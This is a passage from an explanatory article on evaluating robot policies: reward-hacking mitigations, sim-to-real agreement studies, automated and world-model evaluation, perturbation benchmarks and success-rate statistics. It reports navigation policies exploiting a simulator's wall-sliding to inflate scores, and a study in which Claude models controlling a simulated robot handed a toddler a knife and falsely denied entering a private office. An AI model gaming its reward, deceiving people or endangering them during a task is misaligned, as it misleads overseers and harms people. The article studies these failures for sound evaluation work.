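Another approach is to trust the reward less where it seems unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowers the weight of a reward when several networks disagree about the value of an action or several annotators disagree about its reward. The method depends on an assumption about the error in the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$:

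$$\mathbb E\bigl[\,|\hat R(s,a)-R^*(s,a)|\,\bigr]\le f(\sigma_m,\sigma_h)$$

Here $\hat R$ is the proxy reward and $R^*$ is the true one. $\sigma_m$ measures disagreement among the networks, $\sigma_h$ measures disagreement among the annotators, and $f$ increases with both. Large errors therefore occur only where disagreement is high. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in tests with simulated annotators on small grid worlds and simulated walking and hopping robots.

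This assumption probably doesn't hold for wrong-drawer failures. Robometer and RoboReward-8B are separate models, but both scored these failures about as high as successes, so disagreement between them would have given little warning of this shared mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' inverse reward design, the method that steered a simulated robot around lava, looks for doubt in the designer's situation instead. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they had in mind. If $\tilde w$ stands for the weights in the written reward, $w^*$ for the weights the designer really intends and $\tilde M$ for the training environment, then

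$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto \exp\Bigl(\kappa\,\mathbb E\bigl[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid\tilde w,\tilde M\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of a run $\xi$, such as how many squares of grass it crosses. The expectation is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and $\kappa$ sets how good the designer is at writing rewards. From this, Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possible $w^*$.

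Besides the lava case, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested planners on a new map where two sensors indicated different target locations, though they had always indicated the same one in training. A planner that optimized the written reward literally followed one sensor to the wrong squares, while the cautious planner went to a target that both sensors indicated.

The method is hard to apply to a visual reward model because it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the robot can simulate the training environment. The exact calculation also requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written, so the researchers had to approximate it even in a small grid world.

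## The same policies tested in simulation and on real robots

Rollouts in a simulator are easy to run and can reveal failures that don't show up in offline scores, but every simulator gets some of the physics and images wrong. Researchers therefore check simulators with paired tests, running the same policies from matching starting situations in the simulator and on the robot.

Testing the same policies in simulation and on real robots can show whether the simulator ranks them correctly and whether its success rates are accurate. A correct ranking is all a lab needs to choose a checkpoint, but accurate success rates matter when deciding whether a robot is ready for use. A simulator that underestimates every policy's success rate by 30 percentage points still ranks the policies correctly, while one that is accurate to within 5 points can reverse the order of two policies whose real success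 rates differ by 3 points.

### Robots that slid along walls

In an early paired test, *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) trained nine navigation policies by reinforcement learning in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, to steer a small wheeled robot to a given point. They scanned a real room containing cardboard obstacles to make a simulated copy, and ran each policy 45 times in the room and 45 times in the copy. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours.

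They measured success, which meant stopping within 20 cm of the goal, and a score called SPL that also rewards short routes:

$$\text{SPL}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)}$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 if run $i$ succeeded and 0 if not, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest route, and $p_i$ is the distance the robot travelled.

With the collision settings of a 2019 Habitat competition, all but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely. Much of this mismatch came from how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and Habitat measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, so a robot that slid around an obstacle could get credit for a route that passed through it. Policies trained with reinforcement learning learned to exploit this. The real robot can't slide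 along walls in the same way because its bump sensors stop it on contact.

Kadian and colleagues tried different simulator settings for sliding and motor noise without retraining the policies. The best setting had no sliding and no noise. The competition setting also had no noise, so the improvement comes only from turning off sliding.

| Agreement between simulator and robot | Sliding on | Sliding off |
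|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Pearson correlation, SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs in the wrong order on SPL, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

For example, with sliding on, a policy that used only a colour camera had a simulated SPL of 0.69, ahead of a depth-camera policy with 0.64. On the robot, the colour policy scored 0.44 and the depth policy 0.59. With sliding off, their simulated scores were 0.42 and 0.58, close to the robot scores and in the same order.

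The improved figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers used the same nine policies to choose the settings and measure the agreement. The exploit seems to have inflated scores more than it harmed the robots' performance. The three policies trained with sliding averaged an SPL of 0.61 in the real room, compared with 0.55 for the six trained without it. The harm might be greater in larger buildings. In simulated homes and offices, turning sliding off lowered the average from 0.61 to 0.34 for policies trained with it and from 0.63 to 0.46 for the others. A follow-up study, *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), left sliding disabled.

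### How SIMPLER imitates a real test

A robot arm that handles objects is harder to simulate than a robot that only has to avoid them. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests for two common robots. The policies tested had been trained on real recordings, so they could not have learned tricks that work only in the simulator.

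SIMPLER only approximates the real scene. To match the control, the researchers replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the gripper followed its recorded path. To match the images, they pasted a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects, projected real textures onto those objects, and recoloured the arm. In an ablation with three policies and a cabinet, doing all of this cut the average gap between real and simulated success rates from 27 points to 14. Partial matching sometimes made the simulated ranking of the policies less accurate. The researchers suspect that policies perform poorly in scenes whose parts don't look alike.

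They also introduced a measure of ordering, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If $R_i$ is policy $i$'s real success rate and $S_i$ its simulated one,

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\ |R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf 1\bigl[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\bigr]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the simulator orders a pair wrongly, and the mistake then costs as much as the pair's real difference. Each policy contributes its worst mistake. Here are three invented policies in three simulators:

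| | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y | Simulator Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Policy B | 70% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Policy C | 30% | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| MMRV | | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Spearman's rho | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average error in the rates | | 17 points | 27 points | 30 points |

Simulator X swaps policies A and B, whose success rates on the real robot differ by only 10 points, so its MMRV is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3. Simulator Y swaps B and C, which differ by 40 points, so its MMRV is four times as high. Rho is the same for both simulators. Simulator Z ranks all three policies correctly, but its success rates are the least accurate.

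One weakness of MMRV is that a tie in the simulator counts against only the worse policy of the pair. A simulator in which all three policies always failed would therefore get an MMRV of 0.2, better than Simulator Y's.

Li and colleagues tested six policies on the larger of the two robots. Three were checkpoints of one policy, RT-1, including one from the very start of training.

| Task | Real trials per policy | Pearson correlation | MMRV |
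|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a can | 75 | 0.976 | 0.031 |
| Move one object near another | 60 | 0.855 | 0.111 |
| Open or close a drawer | 54 | 0.915 | 0.055 |

Action error on recorded frames tracked real-robot success much less closely than simulation did, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.46 on the same tasks. But including a barely trained checkpoint makes high agreement between simulated and real results easier to reach, since it will fail in almost any simulator. The simulated success rates were also often wrong. The policy RT-2-X succeeded in 48% of real drawer trials and 25% of simulated ones, and Octo-Base moved objects correctly in 35% of real trials and 4% of simulated ones.

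Errors in simulated mass and friction had little effect on how the policies ranked. Varying the can's mass from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction by a factor of eight changed success rates by up to 15%, but the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) for picking up the can stayed at 0.031. The tasks involved mostly rigid objects, so this result may not hold for cloth or rope.

### AutoEval and the policies that SIMPLER misjudged

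Another way to save labour is to test on the real robot but automate the scoring and resetting. In *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model classifies each attempt as a success or failure from the camera image. A second policy, usually trained on 50 to 100 demonstrations, then puts the objects back. If resetting fails repeatedly, the system messages a person. In one 24-hour run, the system completed about 850 rollouts and needed human help three times.

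Zhou and colleagues compared AutoEval with human-run tests of six policies on five tasks, using 50 rollouts per policy on each task for each method. They report an average Pearson correlation of 0.942 and an MMRV of 0.015, and recomputing the correlation from their published counts gives the same value. Across tasks, the correlation is above 0.99 for the two drawer tasks and exactly 1 for the two tasks of moving a toy eggplant in a sink, but only 0.72 for folding a cloth.

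All 12 pairs of success counts at the sink are identical, including 7, 38 and 47 out of 50. Separate sets of 50 rollouts would rarely match so exactly, so people may have rescored the rollouts that AutoEval had run. Such a comparison would test the automatic judge but not the automatic resets. When the researchers checked one run of 50 rollouts, they found three false successes, which followed failed resets.

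The same policies went through SIMPLER on four of the tasks. (Its simulator couldn't handle cloth.) Some of the counts were very far off:

| Task | Policy | Successes, human-run | Successes, AutoEval | Successes, SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | OpenVLA | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Close the drawer | OpenVLA | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Close the drawer | SuSIE | 13 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
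| Eggplant to basket | Open π0 | 7 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Eggplant to basket | MiniVLA | 38 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Eggplant to sink | Open π0 | 47 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Fold the cloth | Open π0 | 3 of 50 | 12 of 50 | not possible |

Calculated from the counts for all six policies, the Pearson correlation between success in SIMPLER and success on real robots is 0.94 for opening the drawer but 0.27 for closing it, and 0.85 for moving the eggplant to the sink but 0.13 for moving it to the basket. No single correction could fix this, because SIMPLER greatly overestimated the success of some policies and greatly underestimated that of others. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the remaining differences in images and physics affect some policies more than others.

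### Soft objects and simulators built from scans

Lee (2026) explains in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that walking is easier to simulate than hammering because the floor stays still, while a hammer pushes and slips against the hand that holds it. Ropes and half-full glasses are harder still, because a rope changes shape and the liquid in a glass flows.

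Some researchers now reconstruct such objects from recordings. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) scanned a robot's workspace with a phone and turned the scan into a cloud of small coloured blobs that a computer can redraw from any angle. They modelled each object as point masses joined by springs, and fitted the springs' stiffness to a video of a person handling the object. They tested checkpoints of ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0, with 16 to 27 real-robot trials per checkpoint.

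| Pearson correlation with real success | Pack a plush toy | Thread a rope through a clip | Push a T-shaped block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reconstruction | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Without fitted physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| Without matched colours | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| IsaacLab, a standard simulator | not possible | 0.237 | 0.649 |

For the plush toy, physics mattered more than colour. With the wrong stiffness, its limbs wouldn't fit into the box. IsaacLab couldn't simulate the toy stably, and approximated the rope as a chain of rigid links. For the rigid block, wrong colours mattered far more than wrong friction. Including checkpoints from different stages of training probably raises all these correlations, as including the early RT-1 checkpoint did for SIMPLER. However, Diffusion Policy's success at packing the toy peaked at 5,000 training steps and fell sharply by 7,000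 both in simulation and on the robot.

Simulated and real results can agree on task success but not on how often a robot causes damage. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies in four settings, with 30 real and 30 simulated rollouts of each policy per setting. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success but 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. Even so, one policy showed the same unsafe behaviour in simulation and on the real arm, opening a drawer only after knocking over an object.

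### Learned video models as test environments

A world model used for testing is a network that generates video of what would happen if the robot took given actions. It needs no hand-built objects or friction equations. A person or another model judges from the video whether the task succeeded. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that such a model should preserve the policy ranking, success and risks seen on real robots, because convincing images are not enough.

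*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports very high agreement between predicted and real success rates for six policies, with a Pearson correlation of 0.983 and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.002. Each policy had 90 real sessions, and GPT-5 judged the videos generated by a world model. But the world model received each policy's whole action sequence, so the policy never had to react to a generated image. If the actions came from the real sessions, as seems likely, a lab would have to run the robot before it could use the evaluator.

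A closed-loop test is more demanding because an error in one generated frame can change the policy's next action. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tests three policies this way on 17 tasks and compares the results with published real success rates. One of its measures pools all 51 policy-task pairs, so differences in task difficulty can raise the correlation.

World models also tend to overestimate success. The baseline models in *DreamTrue* (2026) often show a completed task after a failed grasp. The paper's training method reduces the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points over four policies, but this error is measured against a conventional simulator, with no real trials. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares its two models with real robots and finds that both make tasks look easier than they are. That comparison covers only three policies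 and three tasks, with five real rollouts of each policy per task.

Contact is difficult to learn from images alone because a camera often can't show how firmly a gripper holds something. *Physical Canvas* (2026) combines vision with touch and tests three policies on four tasks, with 60 real scenes per policy and task. Adding supervision on the physical state raised the average correlation within a task from 0.602 to 0.885. The gains were largest for handling a test tube and blocks. Each task's correlation is based on only three policies, each tested in three batches.

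### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A biased simulator can still save work if a lab measures the bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, simulate one policy in many scenes and run it on the real robot in a random few of them. If $f_i$ is the simulated score in scene $i$ and $Y_i$ the real one, with $n$ paired scenes and $N$ others, the estimate is

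$$\hat\mu=\frac1{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}f_i\;+\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

Suppose the policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In the 50 scenes that the lab also runs on the real robot, it succeeds 66% of the time in simulation and 48% on the robot. The correction is −18 points, so the estimated real-world success rate is 52%. This is higher than the 48% from the real trials alone because, judging by the simulated results, those 50 scenes were slightly harder than average.

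The estimate is correct on average even if the simulator is poor, but a poor simulator makes it noisier. With plenty of simulated scenes, most of the noise comes from the correction, whose variance in a single scene is

$$\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_f^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f$$

Here $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and $\rho$ is their Pearson correlation. Real trials alone have a variance of $\sigma_Y^2$, so the simulator helps only if $\rho$ is above $\sigma_f/(2\sigma_Y)$, which is 0.5 when the standard deviations are equal.

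This correlation is across scenes for a single policy, whereas the correlations for SIMPLER were across policies. A simulator could rank policies well and still not predict which scenes a given policy will fail in.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method with about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 real evaluations at a time. For Diffusion Policy, the correlation was 0.72 and the simulator saved over 25% of the real trials needed for an equally precise estimate. For π0 it was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. When they left out the hardest of π0's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator captured the difference between the hard position and the easy ones, but not the smaller differences that remained.

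The researchers averaged 20 simulated rollouts started within a 2 cm square around each real starting position. A policy can succeed and then fail from the same start, so pairing one real rollout with one simulated rollout would have given weaker correlations. Adding simulated rollouts stops helping beyond a certain point, because the correction still depends on 60 real evaluations.

An alternative called a control variate gives the simulator less weight when it predicts poorly. Badithela and colleagues warn that this method can understate its uncertainty when there are few paired trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the original correction with a simulator built from scans.

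### When agreement doesn't carry over

Two studies of the same eggplant task found very different levels of agreement between simulated and real results. Li and colleagues tested three policies on moving an eggplant to a basket, with 24 real trials per policy, and found a correlation of 0.990. Zhou and colleagues used the same simulated scene and a similar real sink to test six policies, and the correlation calculated from their counts is 0.13. The choice of policies may not fully explain the difference. Octo, the only policy family in both studies, succeeded in 43% to 57% of Li and colleagues' simulated trials but only 12% of Zhou and colleagues', so something else in the set-up probably differed too.

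Changing the task can have a similar effect. *WorldFailBench* (2026) used six world models to evaluate four versions of a policy on each of two humanoid robot tasks, sweeping up rubbish and collecting clothes. Which world model was most accurate depended on the task and on whether the researchers were predicting the kind of failure or the stage at which it would occur.

A lab with a new policy design therefore needs some new paired trials, even if its simulator did well on earlier designs. These trials matter most if the lab starts to train policies in the simulator by reinforcement learning. Agreement measured on policies that learned from real demonstrations can't reveal a shortcut like sliding along walls, because their training didn't reward finding one.

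## Tests that change the situation

A success rate measures how well a policy performs in the scenes where it was run. To test how much the rate depends on those scenes, researchers change one feature of the situation, keep the policy, task and success criterion fixed, and measure how much the rate falls. If moving a camera by 10 cm halves the success rate, the original score depended on the camera's position, which is irrelevant to the task. Cowling's runs in dim and bright light were a small test of this kind.

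The comparison works best with paired trials that use the same starting layout and random seed before and after the change. The policy must also succeed fairly often before the change, because the success rate of a policy that always fails can't fall any further.

### Altering the LIBERO benchmark

LIBERO is a collection of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Researchers usually test on 40 of them, which form the most common benchmark for policies that take camera images and a written instruction. Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, with objects shifted by amounts too small to notice. A policy that replays a memorised movement could score close to 100%.

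Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 all succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard benchmark, but when objects were in new positions on one group of ten tasks, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded and π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. When the researchers increased the displacement gradually, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero beyond 0.2 simulator units, and that of π0.5 fell to zero at roughly 0.4.

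Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven features one at a time and tested ten policies. Four of them show the range of results (success rates in per cent):

| Policy | Original | Camera position | Arm's starting pose | Object layout | Image noise | Lighting | Background | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 81.5 |
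| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 72.3 | 51.4 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 61.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 25.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 71.8 |

Across all ten policies, moving the camera lowered the success rate by an average of 62 percentage points, changing the arm's starting pose lowered it by 60, and changing the background lowered it by 23. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but the camera could move up to 75 degrees around the scene or to twice its original distance.

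The first two rows suggest why some policies cope with a moved camera or altered light. A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its close-up view changes little when the main camera is moved. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the main camera, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts. When they blacked out every camera, success fell almost to zero.

They also separated two kinds of layout change. Adding unfamiliar objects to the table hardly affected five of the policies, but moving the target object hurt their performance badly. These policies had apparently learned to ignore clutter but not to find the target in new positions.

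### Policies that ignore the instruction

Rewording the instruction lowered scores by only 25 points on average. A small drop could reflect robustness to wording, but a policy that never used the instruction would show no drop at all. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to test a change that *should* alter what the robot does.

Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate barely changed on LIBERO's object tasks and fell substantially only on the long tasks. They then changed the target, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce that was already in the scene, and updated the success criterion to match. Success dropped nearly to zero, and in the rollouts the policies tended to go for the original object.

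Zhou and colleagues saw similar behaviour. They told a policy to put the salad dressing in the basket. It made the same grasping motion after they removed the dressing, and picked up a can of soup they put in its place. It also carried out the usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters.

Behaviour cloning can easily produce a policy that ignores its instructions. If a training scene always comes with the same task, the images alone determine what the demonstrator does next, so using the instructions doesn't lower the loss.

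Fei and colleagues go too far when they write that models tend to ignore instructions completely. Rewording lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success by 16 points and π0's by 33, which couldn't happen if the words had no effect. The random letters are also weaker evidence than the swapped target, because there is no correct response to them. Much of the *LIBERO-PRO* team went on to write a sequel, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), which describes the same failures but cautions that they don't by themselves establish memorisation. An arm that reaches for the usual spot may be replaying a movement, or it may have failed to recognise the object in its new place.

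### How newer policies have fared

Scores on *LIBERO-Plus* have risen since 2025, when OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 69.6% of the altered scenes and π0 on 53.6%. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for a version of the policy ABot-M0 with no extra training for the altered scenes, compared with 96.8% on the original benchmark. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own policy and about 86% for π0.5. Its policy succeeded in 96.2% of rollouts with a changed starting pose, but the paper reports that moved cameras and large rearrangements remain a problem.

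Training on altered scenes helps with some changes more than others. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Labs can train for the specific changes a benchmark publishes, so a high score may be weak evidence that a policy can handle other changes.

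*LIBERO-Pro2.0* has a harder set of tests, with 22 changes made before the robot starts and 20 made while it is working, such as moving the target halfway through. Across 17 policies, average success ranged from 34% to 71% with the first group and from 35% to 82% with the second. Scores on the unaltered tasks poorly predicted how the policies ranked under these changes. For example, FastWAM beat π0.5 on the unaltered tasks, 97.8% to 93.3%, but lost to it when the changes came during the run, 70.1% to 73.8%.

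The timing of a change also matters, and a change during a run can be harder or easier to handle than one present from the start. The policy LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of rollouts when the object's target location was different from the start, but in 29.2% when the location moved during the run. When the camera was changed, the policy succeeded in 6.3% of rollouts if the change was present from the start and 60.8% if it came during the run, perhaps because part of the task was already done by then.

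### Mirrors and plain panels

None of these benchmarks included mirrors. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced RoboDojo-Mirror, which adds them to eight simulated RoboDojo tasks. The researchers tested four trained robot policies and GPT-6 Astra, a general model that controls the robot by calling tools. They ran 120 rollouts per condition for each trained policy and 40 for GPT-6 Astra.

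| Policy | No mirror | One upright mirror | Two upright mirrors | Mirrored tabletop | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5% | 21.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 46.9 points |
| VPP2 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 27.5% | 40.6 points |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 50.0 points |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7% | 15.8% | 10.0% | 4.2% | 56.7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 10.8 points |

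Near an upright mirror, the arm may fail because it reaches for a reflection or because it hits the glass. To separate these causes, Liu and colleagues replaced the mirrors with non-reflective panels of the same size in the same places, reran WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 from matching starts, and recorded every contact between the robot and a panel.

They then looked at the 77 starts from which a policy succeeded with no panel and with the plain panel, but failed with the mirror. In 47 of these, the robot touched neither the mirror nor the panel, so collisions can't explain all the failures.

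But reflections aren't the whole explanation either, and for a single mirror they may be a small part of it. With two mirrors, WALL-OSS had 25 starts from which it failed only with the mirrors and 2 from which it failed only with the plain panels, so it must have succeeded 23 more times with the panels. The same subtraction gives approximate counts for every case, assuming that the pairs use the mirror runs in the main results:

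| Successes out of 120 | Nothing added | Plain panels | Mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS, one panel or mirror | 81 | 31 | 26 |
| WALL-OSS, two | 81 | 41 | 18 |
| Awomo-0.5, one | 73 | 28 | 19 |
| Awomo-0.5, two | 73 | 47 | 8 |

WALL-OSS lost 55 successes with one mirror and 50 with a plain, non-reflective panel. A panel can get in the arm's way, and it also adds a large unfamiliar object to the image. Reflections seem to reduce success much more with two mirrors, especially for Awomo-0.5.

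The mirrored tabletop isolates the effect of reflections better because it adds no obstacle, although it doesn't control for the table looking different. On three grasping tasks, VPP2's success fell from 97.8% to 4.4%. In 95.6% of its rollouts, up from zero, the gripper closed and lifted without the object between its fingers, so the policy was still attempting the grasp but in the wrong place.

GPT-6 Astra touched the upright mirrors more often than any other policy, in 55% of rollouts with one mirror and 85% with two, yet its performance dropped the least. Liu and colleagues warn against ranking the policies by these results because the policies had different limits on how long they could run.

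The effect also appeared on a real arm, with 40 trials per condition. π0.5's success rate fell from 77.5% to 52.5% with an upright mirror and to 27.5% with a mirrored tabletop. FastWAM's fell from 60% to 30% with the upright mirror and to 10% with the mirrored tabletop.

### Text answers and robot behaviour

In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on the same six everyday scenarios in two formats, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version. When controlling the robot, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

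These two figures describe different kinds of failure. The office count depends on what the model believed, because a false denial is dishonest only if the speaker has some idea of the truth. The knife count depends only on what the robot did, so a model would add to it whether it recognised the knife or mistook it for a toy.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues blame much of the bad behaviour on models failing to understand their surroundings. The written versions support this, because the model receives a correct description of the scene and usually chooses well. The comparison is imperfect, since a model controlling a robot also has to plan and carry out a long series of actions, and may lose track of a danger it noticed earlier.

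A lab could narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. For example, it could add accurate written labels for the objects in view and leave the rest of the task as it is. If the knife no longer reached the toddler, the model had probably failed to recognise the knife or notice the child. If it still did, the fault would lie in the model's choice or in its control of the arm. The lab could also ask the model to name the object just before the robot picked it up.

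Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, and they say the rates don't reflect how often those failures would happen in the real world. The 30% result is evidence that a model can give good written answers and still run a robot less safely than those answers suggest.

### Axes of variation

A lab can describe a test's coverage by listing the factors it varied, such as light or camera position, with the range and number of settings for each. Fei and colleagues varied seven factors, with 21 subdivisions. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) focuses on changes to what the robot sees, including degraded images, delayed camera feeds and inconsistent images from different cameras. It covers 12 kinds of change in about 196,000 simulated rollouts and 200 real ones.

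Testing every combination of settings soon becomes impractical. Five settings on each of six axes give $5^6=15{,}625$ scenes. At one minute per rollout, running each scene once would take about 260 hours, and a seventh axis would raise the number of scenes to 78,125.

Changing one axis at a time from a standard scene takes only $1+6\times4=25$ scenes, but it never tests two changes together. A different choice of 25 scenes covers every *pair* of settings. Number the settings on each axis from 0 to 4, let $a$ and $b$ each run from 0 to 4, and set the six axes to

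$$a,\quad b,\quad a+b,\quad a+2b,\quad a+3b,\quad a+4b$$

keeping only the remainder after dividing by 5. For any two axes, each of the 25 pairs of settings then occurs exactly once. If a policy fails in one of these scenes, the lab still has to find out which pair was responsible, and four out of five combinations of three settings are missing.

### Combinations of changes

Pairs matter because changes can be worse together than their separate effects suggest. Fei and colleagues tested this with OpenVLA-OFT, using 2,000 rollouts for each change and each pair of changes. Their measure is a covariance, but its sign comes down to a simple comparison. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with no change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. The changes make each other worse if

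$$s_{11}<\frac{s_{10}\,s_{01}}{s_{00}}$$

The success rate fell from 97.1% to 59.7% with a moved camera and to 76.7% with image noise. If these effects were independent, the success rate with both changes would be about 47% (59.7% × 76.7% / 97.1%). A lower rate would mean that the changes interact. Fei and colleagues found that success rates under pairs of changes were consistently lower than this kind of prediction.

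*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a far bigger effect. Five policies succeeded 70% to 99% of the time under certain single changes, but only 9% to 13% of the time when the researchers combined those changes. If one pair of changes hadn't interacted, OpenVLA-OFT should have succeeded about 68% of the time, but its measured success rate was 12.5%.

That result looks suspicious because five quite different policies all scored close to one in eight, within four points of one another, on a test with eight tasks. Perhaps the combined changes left one task possible and made the other seven impossible for any robot. The researchers watched 19,776 rollouts over six rounds of review to check their scenes. But the 1,648 scenes they reviewed are close to the 1,680 that 40 tasks with 42 single changes each would produce, so the review may not have included the combinations.

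### Searching for failures

A lab can use each result to choose the next scene instead of laying out a grid in advance. On a single axis, if a policy succeeds with the target in its usual place and fails with it 40 cm away, the lab can try 20 cm, then 10 or 30 depending on the result. Testing five distances this way locates the limit to within about 1 cm, provided that success falls steadily with distance and the lab runs each distance enough times to be sure of the result. With many axes, a program can start from the scenes with the lowest success rates, make small changes to them, and keep the new scenes that have even lower success rates.

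In a less adaptive test, Fei and colleagues generated scenes automatically, ran four policies on them, and sorted the resulting 10,030 scenes into five levels of difficulty by how often those policies succeeded. A later policy may succeed more often on the hardest level partly because its weaknesses differ from those of the original four.

### Whether the altered scenes are representative

An obvious objection is that few robots will ever work on a mirror, and that a benchmark full of strange scenes makes policies look worse than they would be in use. This is true of the average scores. If $w_i$ is the share of a robot's working time spent in situation $i$ and $s_i$ its success rate there, its overall success rate is

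$$S=\sum_i w_i s_i$$

The altered benchmarks measure the success rate $s_i$ in each condition, but the weights are chosen for convenience. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded 77.5% of the time on an ordinary table and 27.5% on a mirrored one. Its overall success rate would fall by half a percentage point if 1% of its jobs were on mirrored surfaces, and by 25 points if half of them were.

These tests show what a policy depends on, which is useful even before anyone knows how common each situation is. A buyer with polished worktops can act on the mirror result without knowing how common polished worktops are. A policy that fetches the soup when told to fetch the tomato sauce has a fault that matters wherever people give it instructions. But a search that finds 40 failing scenes in 100 tries doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use, because it was designed to find failures.

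To estimate that rate, a lab has to sample scenes in roughly the proportions the robot will encounter them. The humanoid test from Artificial Analysis partly does this. Each model practises on five scenes per task, keeps only its notes and code, and then gets ten new scenes in which the room, lighting, layout and details of the task have all changed. The score on the new scenes is a better guide to how the model will do in unfamiliar rooms than a score on the practice scenes would be, but when a model fails, nobody can tell which change caused it.

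## Counting successes on real robots

Researchers judge offline scores, rewards and simulators by how well they agree with success on real robots. But a success rate from a few rollouts is itself a rough estimate. If a policy succeeds in 7 of 10 rollouts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 40% to 89%.

That range is a 95% Wilson interval. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of studies. For an observed success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ rollouts, the ends of the interval are

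$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 35 of 50 | 56% to 81% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |
| 350 of 500 | 66% to 74% |

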